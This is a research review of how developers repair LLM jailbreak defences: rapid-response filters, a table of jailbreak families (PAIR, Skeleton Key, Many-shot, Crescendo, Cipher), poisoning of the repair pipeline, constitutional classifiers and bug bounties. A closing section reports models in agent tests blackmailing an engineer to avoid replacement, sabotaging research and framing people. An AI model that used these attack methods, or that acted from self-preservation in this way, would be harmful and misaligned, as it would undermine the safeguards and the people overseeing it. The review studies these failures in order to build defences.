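Newer chatbots have stronger filters, but specialists still get past them. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 documentation that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch. The institute developed some of them within hours. They worked throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not seem to make the model less capable.

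OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and mitigated them before release. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These attacks are hard to compare with those of 2023 because the institute's testers are experts with privileged access, while in 2023 anyone could copy a working prompt from Reddit. GPT-5.6 may well be much safer against attacks by ordinary users, but its developers were still repairing particular attacks and expecting variants.

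## Filters retrained on one example of each jailbreak

Outsiders who study a public chatbot rarely know which attacks its developer trained on, so they can't tell whether a fix also blocks attacks that weren't in the training data. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the training attacks themselves and keeping a variant of each out of training. They noted that nobody had built a model that resists every jailbreak, and that attackers had publicly broken even some of the strongest defences within hours of release. They proposed an alternative, *rapid response*, in which a developer expects new jailbreaks to succeed at first, watches for them, and retrains a filter to block the whole family after seeing only a few examples.

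### Six families, each with a hidden variant

The researchers picked six published jailbreak methods that don't require access to a model's weights. They also made a second version of each to imitate an attacker who adapts a method after a developer blocks it.

| Family | Version the defence could learn from | Hidden variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewords the request until it works | Also translates, misspells or garbles some words |
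| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside a table or program to complete | Places it inside a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Steers a conversation gradually to the forbidden topic | Also encodes the user's messages |
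| Cipher | Writes the request in one of two codes | Uses a third code |

The researchers ran every attack on 100 harmful requests to get training examples, on another 100 to test the attack families the defence had seen, and on a third 100 to test the hidden variants. The sets did not overlap, so a filter could not do well just by memorising requests. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an openly available classifier that checks the user's message before it reaches the model. Another language model judged whether an attack had produced a harmful answer.

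Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer only after sending it, perhaps because the review is slow or the user sees each word as the model writes it. The first harmful answer therefore always reaches the user.

The guard stopped every ordinary many-shot attack, so the researchers added text telling it to rate the messages as safe. This worked because the guard is a language model that follows instructions.

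### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Training a filter on a single jailbreak would probably teach it to catch little more than that one prompt. Peng and colleagues therefore use *jailbreak proliferation*, in which a language model writes many more attacks like the one observed. They give the model (Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiment) an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy and structure to the new request. They repeat this about 1,000 times for each jailbreak family, across many harmful requests.

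For the hypothetical library assistant, proliferation would turn the story about a librarian into a thousand stories that reveal other private information. Proliferation changes the attacker's goal much more than the method. Automated searches for new jailbreaks are instead meant to find methods nobody has seen.

Many of the generated prompts were poor copies. In one, a request for instructions to build a bomb became a request for a household device that warns neighbours of an emergency. The researchers seem to have kept such failures, because the training data contains as many generated prompts as there were attempts (about 5,000 or 6,000, depending on the target). The defence worked well despite these errors, though training on them may have made it block some harmless requests.

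### Five repairs compared

Each of the five repair methods used the observed jailbreaks, the generated ones and a set of harmless prompts.

The crudest filter rejected any message that matched one of a set of word patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each known attack, with up to five tries to match the attack without matching any known harmless prompt. An embedding filter used a simple statistical classifier trained on lists of numbers representing each message's meaning.

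Two methods changed only the text that a model reads. One gave the guard the five known attacks most similar to the new message as examples. The other used a language model to write short reminders, such as to consider the request carefully, for the system to add to suspicious messages.

The last method, fine-tuning the guard, trained Llama Guard 2 on all the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. It was the most effective method on both tests. After one observed example per family, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the seen families and 93.6% on the hidden variants.

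Dividing the cut in attack success for hidden variants by the cut for seen families gives a fix transfer of 0.94. KataGo's first repair had a transfer of only 0.16, although that figure comes from an attacker trained to beat repaired networks. The gap between seen families and hidden variants is wider when measured in attempts per success. An attacker would need more than 240 times as many attempts as before with a seen family, but only about 16 times as many with a hidden variant.

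The word patterns also did well on the seen families, cutting the attacks' success rate more than fifteenfold after one example of each. They lost much more of their effect on the hidden variants than the fine-tuned guard did, as one would expect of a filter that a misspelling can defeat. A developer who tested only on seen families could therefore have mistaken them for a good substitute for fine-tuning. The embedding filter also lost much of its effect on the variants. The method of showing the guard similar attacks held up better, and the added reminders sometimes worked better on the variants than on the seen families.

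### What the generated examples added

Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer generated prompts, adding copies of the observed jailbreaks to keep the training set the same size. With only copies and no generated prompts, attacks on the system with the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over seen families and hidden variants. With the full set of generated prompts, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Proliferation therefore cut successful attacks by a factor of about nine, even though the researchers had observed only one real attack per family.

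The other methods gained less. The average jailbreak success rate roughly halved for the word patterns and the embedding filter. Without generated prompts, the added reminders beat both the word patterns and the fine-tuned guard, but they barely improved with more generated prompts.

The strength of the model that wrote the prompts mattered less than the number of prompts. Peng and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights. Going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the jailbreaks' success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though not every step up helped. The other defences hardly benefited. They suggest that a stronger model may write less varied prompts or be more likely to refuse to write them.

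### The cost to harmless requests

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable. Fine-tuning the guard increased these refusals the least.

This was an easy test, however. The researchers set the fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data the same as before. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the result to the guard adapting to WildChat, because Llama Guard 2 had probably not trained on it. Moderation tools had also removed inappropriate conversations from WildChat, which probably left few prompts that look like attacks.

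A developer would learn more from harmless requests that resemble the blocked attacks, such as requests to complete a program or explain a coded message. Canesse and colleagues' harmless neighbours are requests of this kind.

### How demanding the hidden variants were

The result is good evidence that training on one example can protect against modest changes to a known jailbreak. Some of the changes were very small. A many-shot attack with more examples is still the same attack, and a filter trained on requests hidden in tables and programs has a good chance of recognising one hidden in a paragraph. Misspelling is also a small change, but resistance to it is useful because it had made many of the role-play prompts that OpenAI blocked in November 2023 work again. The new codes are a larger change.

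The defence always received an example from every jailbreak family in the test, so the experiment can't show how well it would work against a new family. Training on five of the six families and testing on the sixth would have given some idea, using the same data.

The researchers also chose the variants in advance, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained filter. A text filter could have the same problem as the final Go defender, which resisted an unfamiliar ring attack but lost to an attacker trained against it. The 93.6% figure applies to an attacker who tries one planned change, and is probably too high for one who keeps changing the prompt based on what the filter lets through.

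### Later tests of quick repair

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *AdaptiveGuard*, that guards can learn a new attack type from very few examples. They built a small guard that flags messages unlike its original training data and then trains on each one it flags. They used ten attack types, with about 50 prompts of each for training and another 50 for testing. The guard reached its best score after a median of two prompts, compared with four for Llama Guard. Encoded and translated requests took longer to learn.

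The held-back prompts applied the same attack method to other harmful requests, so these results should be compared with Peng and colleagues' 99.6%, not their 93.6%. One guard learned all ten jailbreak types in sequence and was tested on each type just after learning it. It blocked every held-back prompt in those tests.

Yang and colleagues report that the guard kept an F1 score of 85% on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms. An 85% score doesn't rule out the guard blocking many safe prompts. If they counted unsafe prompts as the positive class, as is usual, a guard that blocked everything would score about 80%.

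*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested repairs in the order the attacks appeared. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023, partly drawn from the collection used in Shen and colleagues' study. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week raised the share of jailbreaks detected over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

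The detector did just as well when it retrained on its own labels for the new prompts instead of human ones, provided it had started with a full month of human labels. When it started with only one week of human labels, its false alarm rate never got as low as 0.1%.

The jailbreaks changed gradually, which made it easier for the detector to keep up. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for their favourites. The researchers sampled popular and rising templates for each day and attached different harmful requests. Weekly updates would therefore often include templates the detector had already been trained on. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector.

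They then tried two automated attacks that were not in the collection. The weekly-trained detector had detected ten months of jailbreaks almost perfectly, but it gave little protection against this different kind of attack. Among prompts that had produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those using the odd-looking strings of 2023 and 10% of those using AutoDAN, another automated method.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that looks for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it treats the rest of the prompt as a jailbreak. The monitor caught 79% of the successful string attacks and 51% of those using AutoDAN. It also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the detector's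 rate, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. Rapid response needs a tool like this because somebody has to notice the first example of a jailbreak before anyone can generate more.

### Attackers that answer the repair

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran two rounds in which an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. The defender was an open model that already had one of the stronger protections against jailbreaks. The attacker began with strategies from ten research papers, analyzed its failed attempts and trained on its successful ones. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse the prompts that had worked. For each score, the attacker had eight attempts at each of 100 new requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

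| Defender | Attacker's success before training against it | After training against it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 73% |
| After one repair | 4% | 9% |
| After two repairs | 7% | Not tested |

This is a better outcome than KataGo's developers achieved. The attacker's success against a different model rose from 39% to 60% over the two rounds, so the attacker was still improving. It also changed methods. After the first repair, fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of its successful strategies to less than 5%, while abstract technical language and indirect questions became more common. But two rounds are too few to show whether repairs would keep the attacker's success rate low, and the 7% was measured before the attacker had trained against the second repair.

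The repairs worked much less well against *Simple Adaptive Attack*, a published method from outside this contest that the attacking model had not studied. It succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after one repair and 38% after two. The first repair cut the attacking model's success by about 95% but this method's by only 4%, a fix transfer of 0.04. These figures probably overstate the harm, since they depend on a simple scoring rule, and a language model rated most of the original defender's answers safe. Four other outside attacks had rarely or never worked on the original defender, so they provide little evidence about transfer.

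The defender's average score on ten general tests stayed at about 56% after the repairs. But its score on school mathematics fell from 75% to 68%, and its score on one programming test rose from 29% to 43%.

### Written policies instead of retraining

Developers can also store what they learn from a failure as text. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews each task an agent completes. If the agent did something harmful, the model writes a short policy stating when it applies, what warning signs to check for and how to respond. The system groups related policies under a more general rule, which may cover variants that none of the specific policies mention. Before each new task, the system adds the most relevant policies to the agent's instructions, without changing the model's weights.

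Le and colleagues tested it with two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts based on the defended agent's replies. The table shows how often they succeeded against an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| What the system stores | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Past successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Policies written from those attacks | 28.1% | 14.0% |
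| Policies grouped under general rules | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Storing the attacks themselves is close to fixing each failure individually, and that alone removed more than half of the successful attacks. Stating the lesson more generally cut the remaining successes by more than half. This supports Peng and colleagues' finding that a defence works better when it has more than the original example to learn from, this time in a setting where attackers could respond to the defence.

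How the written policies compare with other defences depends heavily on the model. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming succeeded 35.2% of the time against the best existing defence Le and colleagues tried. On Kimi K3, which resists these attacks better to begin with, it succeeded 13.9% of the time against the best existing defence and 10.5% against the written policies.

In a separate run on another model, GLM 5.2, the researchers stopped adding policies after the first 100 harmful requests while X-Teaming continued its attacks. X-Teaming's overall success rate was 13.4%, compared with 23.4% against an undefended agent and 9.4% when the system kept adding policies. The fixed set of policies therefore kept most of the benefit, even though the attacker could continue probing it.

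However, the same attacking program produced both the early failures and the later attempts. Le and colleagues also cleared the system's memory before each new benchmark, so they did not test whether policies learned from one kind of attack help against a very different kind. They expect the system to work less well in that case, because it may have no relevant policy or may fail to retrieve the right one.

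Fourteen of the policies, written after 11 harmful episodes, also raised refusals of harmless agent tasks from 0% to 5.1%. Some legitimate tasks include a step that looks harmful on its own, so a system that keeps learning can mistake such a task for a failure and then block similar ones.

### When attackers supply the training data

A repair system that learns automatically from attacks gives attackers some control over what it learns. Peng and colleagues warned that someone who knew how rapid response worked might exploit it, and *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes such an attack. The attacker submits a jailbreak that also contains instructions for the model that generates the training examples. In one test, the guard trained on those examples blocked 98% of harmless prompts about professional law.

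Using a generating model trained to ignore planted instructions reduced this to 0%. The researchers still expect automated attacks to find instructions that work on any generating model. A developer could have people check each reported jailbreak before using it, but that would slow a defence whose main advantage is speed. Generating the attacks from written rules avoids this weakness because no attacker supplies the examples.

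## Filters trained on attacks generated from written rules

Anthropic's researchers first tried to stop jailbreaks in the usual way, by fine-tuning a model on successful attacks. The training did not reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore started with a written list of what the model may and may not discuss, and used it to generate training data for a filter.

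### From a list of subjects to a filter

They call the list a *constitution*. It has forbidden categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. For the hypothetical library assistant, the forbidden category would be other members' loan records, and the permitted ones might include a member's own loans, opening hours and stories set in libraries.

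A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. The researchers also translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these methods. They add ordinary harmless requests from contractors.

They train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, updates its score after every word or part of a word, and stops the answer partway if the score gets too high, which the filters Peng and colleagues tested could not do. In a test on about 10,000 attacks, the output classifier let harmful information through before stopping the answer in 1.17% of cases.

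Training on the permitted categories also helps the filter catch attacks. Classifiers trained without them caught far fewer attacks for the same number of false alarms. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry gives both high scores, so its developers must set a lenient threshold to avoid blocking students, and more attacks get through.

This method still uses observed attacks, because some of the disguises come from known jailbreaks. But the developer no longer has to infer from a few examples what the next attack will share with them. Attackers can keep inventing disguises, but a useful answer still has to contain the forbidden information, which the output classifiers check for. These classifiers did better on attacks whose disguises were absent from the training data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new disguise in the question does not necessarily make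 the answer look new. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to produce worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

The filter therefore covers more than a fix aimed at particular attack techniques, but only for the subjects on its list. The researchers did not train their chemical-weapons filter to stop someone planning a bank robbery, for example. The filter also leaves the model's own tendencies unchanged, so switching it off removes all the protection it provides.

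### Two months of attacks on the prototype

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part. The researchers estimate from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

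None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The best participant's reports combined answered six questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's. Some of the higher scores also overstate the harm, because the automatic grader could give points to long, rambling answers that weren't much use.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Unlike Redwood's story generator, a chatbot can't make up for refusals on this scale by trying again. The experiment therefore showed that a very strict filter can resist a long search, but not whether a filter lenient enough for ordinary use can.

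Simon Willison objected to the choice of goal on his weblog because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His objection matters most if an attacker needs only one or two answers, but Sharma and colleagues assume that making a weapon takes many steps.

The researchers illustrate this with a simple model, in which an amateur completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on the best participant's results, they assume that 60% of the answers obtained through the filter are detailed and the rest partial. Each step then succeeds 77% of the time. The chance of completing every step of a 50-step project falls from about 8% without the filter to about two in a million with it. The chance for a three-step project falls only from 86% to 46%. The researchers caution that this is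 not a precise estimate, partly because a real amateur could recover from some mistakes by asking again.

### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a filter that covered only chemical weapons and took less compute to run, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted subjects. They tested it on synthetic attacks, including 5,681 that used disguises absent from its training. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the filter, a cut of about 95%. However, the researchers had chosen the filter's thresholds partly by how well they worked on their jailbreak dataset.

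The filter raised refusals of ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

People with chemistry questions would notice the filter more. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, it blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% the model already refused. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. These higher rates weren't visible in the overall average, as with Canesse and colleagues' harmless neighbours. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer questions.

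### The public challenge of February 2025

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a model guarded by such a filter and asked them to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. No one got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to several questions.

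Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after seven questions were answered, the eighth took at least three more hours. Contractors could defeat Redwood's final classifier in 2022 much faster, in 26 minutes, but Redwood counted a single bad sentence as a failure. By a comparable standard, one answered question would count as a failure in the 2025 challenge, and 339 people got past the first.

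The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained the filter as attacks came in.

On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed contained less of the expected detail, on average, than an unguarded model's answers. But participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so the same methods might have produced more detailed answers with further attempts.

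### Finding and repairing new jailbreaks

By May 2025 Anthropic had made these classifiers part of AI Safety Level 3, its precautions for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain weapons of mass destruction. The company expected people to keep finding jailbreaks, so it set up a process for repairing the classifiers.

Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. A skilled person who took 50 hours to find one would earn up to $520 an hour. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty round on filters that the company had not yet deployed publicly, so that it could fix them before anyone relied on them. After release, slower and more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that the live filter missed, and outside firms monitor public forums and black markets.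 Customers with a legitimate need for blocked material can apply for access without the filter, which reduces the harm from over-refusal.

When somebody finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can generate variations on it, a method called jailbreak proliferation, and retrain the classifiers on them. To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the attacks on the prototype by date. After it trained the classifiers on variations of the earlier attacks, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though releasing the new classifier could take days. False alarms on the biology questions in GPQA rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

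This held-out test is more realistic than one with variants invented by researchers, because real attackers produced the later prompts. But those prompts came from the same programme as the earlier ones, and many people probably kept refining methods they had already tried. Nobody was attacking the retrained filter, so the test was also not adaptive.

Anthropic says it can often repair a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, while a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months and require a new design. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic considers this tolerable because it assumes that a weapons project needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a repair would interrupt it. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker if an attacker can get everything useful quickly.

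The repair process also depends on Anthropic learning about the jailbreak. A person who finds one and keeps it secret could keep using it until the monitoring catches them or somebody else reports the same method. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a weapons-maker would find a jailbreak well before everyone who is looking for rewards or publicity. This argument would fail if private buyers paid more for jailbreaks than Anthropic does, so the company also looks for signs of such sales.

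### The successor system of January 2026

Further testing revealed attacks that split a forbidden request across harmless text or disguised the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that two such attacks also made the model less capable, lowering Claude Opus 4's score on the hardest GPQA questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

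Both kinds of attack worked because one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It needed no special training. They took the kind of classifier they already used for inputs and kept running it as the answer was generated. This resembles Stone's root cause analysis for software, because the change removed a weakness that several attacks shared.

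An exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the researchers next tried to reduce the compute needed. In a two-stage version, a small classifier screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that scores the guarded model's internal signals as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already computed those signals. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores. This works better than using either score alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

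The researchers paid people to try to make each system answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
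| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the gain in protection is less certain because there were so few serious jailbreaks. At the old pair's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding two could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight serious jailbreaks when the old rate would have produced about 19, although the researchers changed the questions and rewards after the second system.

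The size of the reduction in over-refusal also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the old pair refused only 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, participants found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that got answers to all eight questions. Participants in the paid programme had found no such method for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped searchers would find, and this one may have missed some on the final version.

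### How long government testers needed

The UK AI Security Institute has tested systems from several companies, so its figures are a useful check on what developers report about their own filters. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that made the earlier system answer questions about biological misuse. Getting such answers from the later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

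The institute doesn't name the two systems, so this comparison is not a before-and-after test of a single repair. It attributes the wider progress to safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. It still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so defenders can't count on answers getting much worse when an attacker gets past a filter.

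The progress was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies gives a time of five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A filter built around a list of subjects would produce this kind of gap, since it covers only the subjects its developers listed. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and the institute found that a company's effort on its defences mattered more.

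These defenses don't help much with models whose weights are public. Davies found them 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed models. Users can easily remove the refusals and disable any filter, and the developer can't fix copies that other people are running.

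## Blackmail in agent tests: training on the scenario and training on the reasons

A filter based on a list of forbidden subjects can't stop a model that misbehaves on its own initiative in an ordinary-looking email. In 2025, researchers found a failure of this kind when models resorted to blackmail in agent tests, and Anthropic has since compared several ways of fixing it.

### The blackmail scenario

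In May 2025, Anthropic described the failure in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it tested the model. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. These implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

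Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared Opus 4's values and was more capable. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

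Anthropic later ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to The Decoder. In one transcript, a model told to serve American interests described blackmail as an ethical grey area, then wrote that being shut down would stop it from serving those interests.

### Looking for the cause

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, training on other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When it faced a dilemma as an agent, it apparently fell back on what it had learned in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to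 predict huge amounts of text, including a good deal of science fiction about treacherous machines.

Some evidence supports this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which may mean its safety training was tied to that name. It still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misconduct, which counts against the idea that the training was causing the misconduct.

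This resembles Stone's root cause analysis, but Kutasov and colleagues had to test their diagnosis mainly by building fixes based on it and seeing whether they worked. A fix can work for reasons its designers didn't have in mind.

### Good conduct, then good reasons

The obvious fix was to train the model to behave well in situations like those where it had failed. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. They measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

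| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good conduct in very similar situations cut misconduct by only about a third. This is a surprisingly poor result for a technique-level fix tested so close to its training data. Peng and colleagues' guard classifier did far better after training on one example of each jailbreak and many generated variants of it.

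For the next version, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model was writing its responses, then removed them before training. The best set of instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. As before, the AI didn't misbehave in any transcript, but it was now more likely to explain why, whereas the earlier responses had often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on these responses cut misconduct by about 86%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

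The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning step for all of these datasets, so the explanations were part of its visible answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model's separate reasoning was at fault.

### Advice to people with a dilemma

The most efficient dataset contained no scenarios like the test. In it, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight asks the model for advice. In one example, a designer of cyber defences for a power grid asks how far to loosen a rule that requires human approval for large automated responses. The model declines to name a figure, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automation more authority.

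A comparable dataset for the hypothetical library assistant might include a librarian's question about whether to tell a worried father what his adult daughter has been reading. It would leave out disguised requests for loan records.

Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the three tests as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios. The advice-trained model also got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues give the audit result considerable weight, since a model can do well on tests that resemble its training data without behaving better elsewhere.

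They made the dataset in six steps, starting from Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. (This is a different document from the list of subjects behind Anthropic's filters.) They divided the constitution into sections, generated situations that bear on each, and had Claude draft a user's message for each situation. Claude then reviewed and rewrote the message, and answered it with added instructions to respect the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to follow that section more closely.

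The last step, rewriting the answer, accounted for almost all of the improvement. Without it, misconduct rose to 19%, not much better than with no extra training. Skipping the rewrite of the user's message raised misconduct only to 2%, within the margin of error. Training on thousands of conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore achieved little unless the answers were very good. But rewriting the answers may have changed the advice, the reasons and the tone all at once, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

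The advice data was also closer to the failure than it looks. The researchers began by telling the generating model that they were worried about an AI willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and they asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. The dataset therefore targeted the suspected cause of the failure while avoiding the form of the test, which makes it a disposition-level fix. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same three tests, so the best one's score on those tests is probably somewhat inflated by selection. The audit is a useful check on that score.

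### Documents and stories about AI

If pretraining taught the model to expect AI systems to behave badly, training on more pretraining-style text might change that expectation. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents written to look like pretraining text, including blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. They then gave each model a small amount of ordinary chat training.

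Training on more than 300 million tokens of such documents, some of them stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on positive fiction, cut it from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, in models with little other safety training, so they can't be compared directly with the fall from 22% to 1%.

Many of the stories showed an AI handling a hard conversation with a user, and none were about blackmail. They described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries and staying calm. In separate experiments, adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by factors of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and acknowledge that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

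The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning in environments meant to teach harmlessness. Adding tools to such environments also helped slightly, even though the tools were useless for the task and the user's request stayed the same. This fits the diagnosis of a gap in the training, because the tools made the setting in which the model practised good behaviour look more like an agent's.

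### What training on the test hid in Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used the scenario training in only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved, and could no longer have used that test to detect it.

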